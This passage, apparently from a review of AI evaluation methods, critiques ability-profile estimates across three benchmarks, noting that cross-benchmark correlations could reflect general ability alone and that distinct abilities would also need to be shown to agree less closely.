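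The profiles' estimates were weak for abilities with fewer than ten questions in a benchmark, and only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten in all three. For 14 of those 19, the models' estimated abilities correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. These correlations are encouraging, but general ability alone could produce them, as in the study by Desai and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues would also need to show that scores for different abilities, such as polynomials and graph theory, agree less closely. The same test would apply to *SkillEval* (2026), a later method that also aims to give models interpretable ability profiles.
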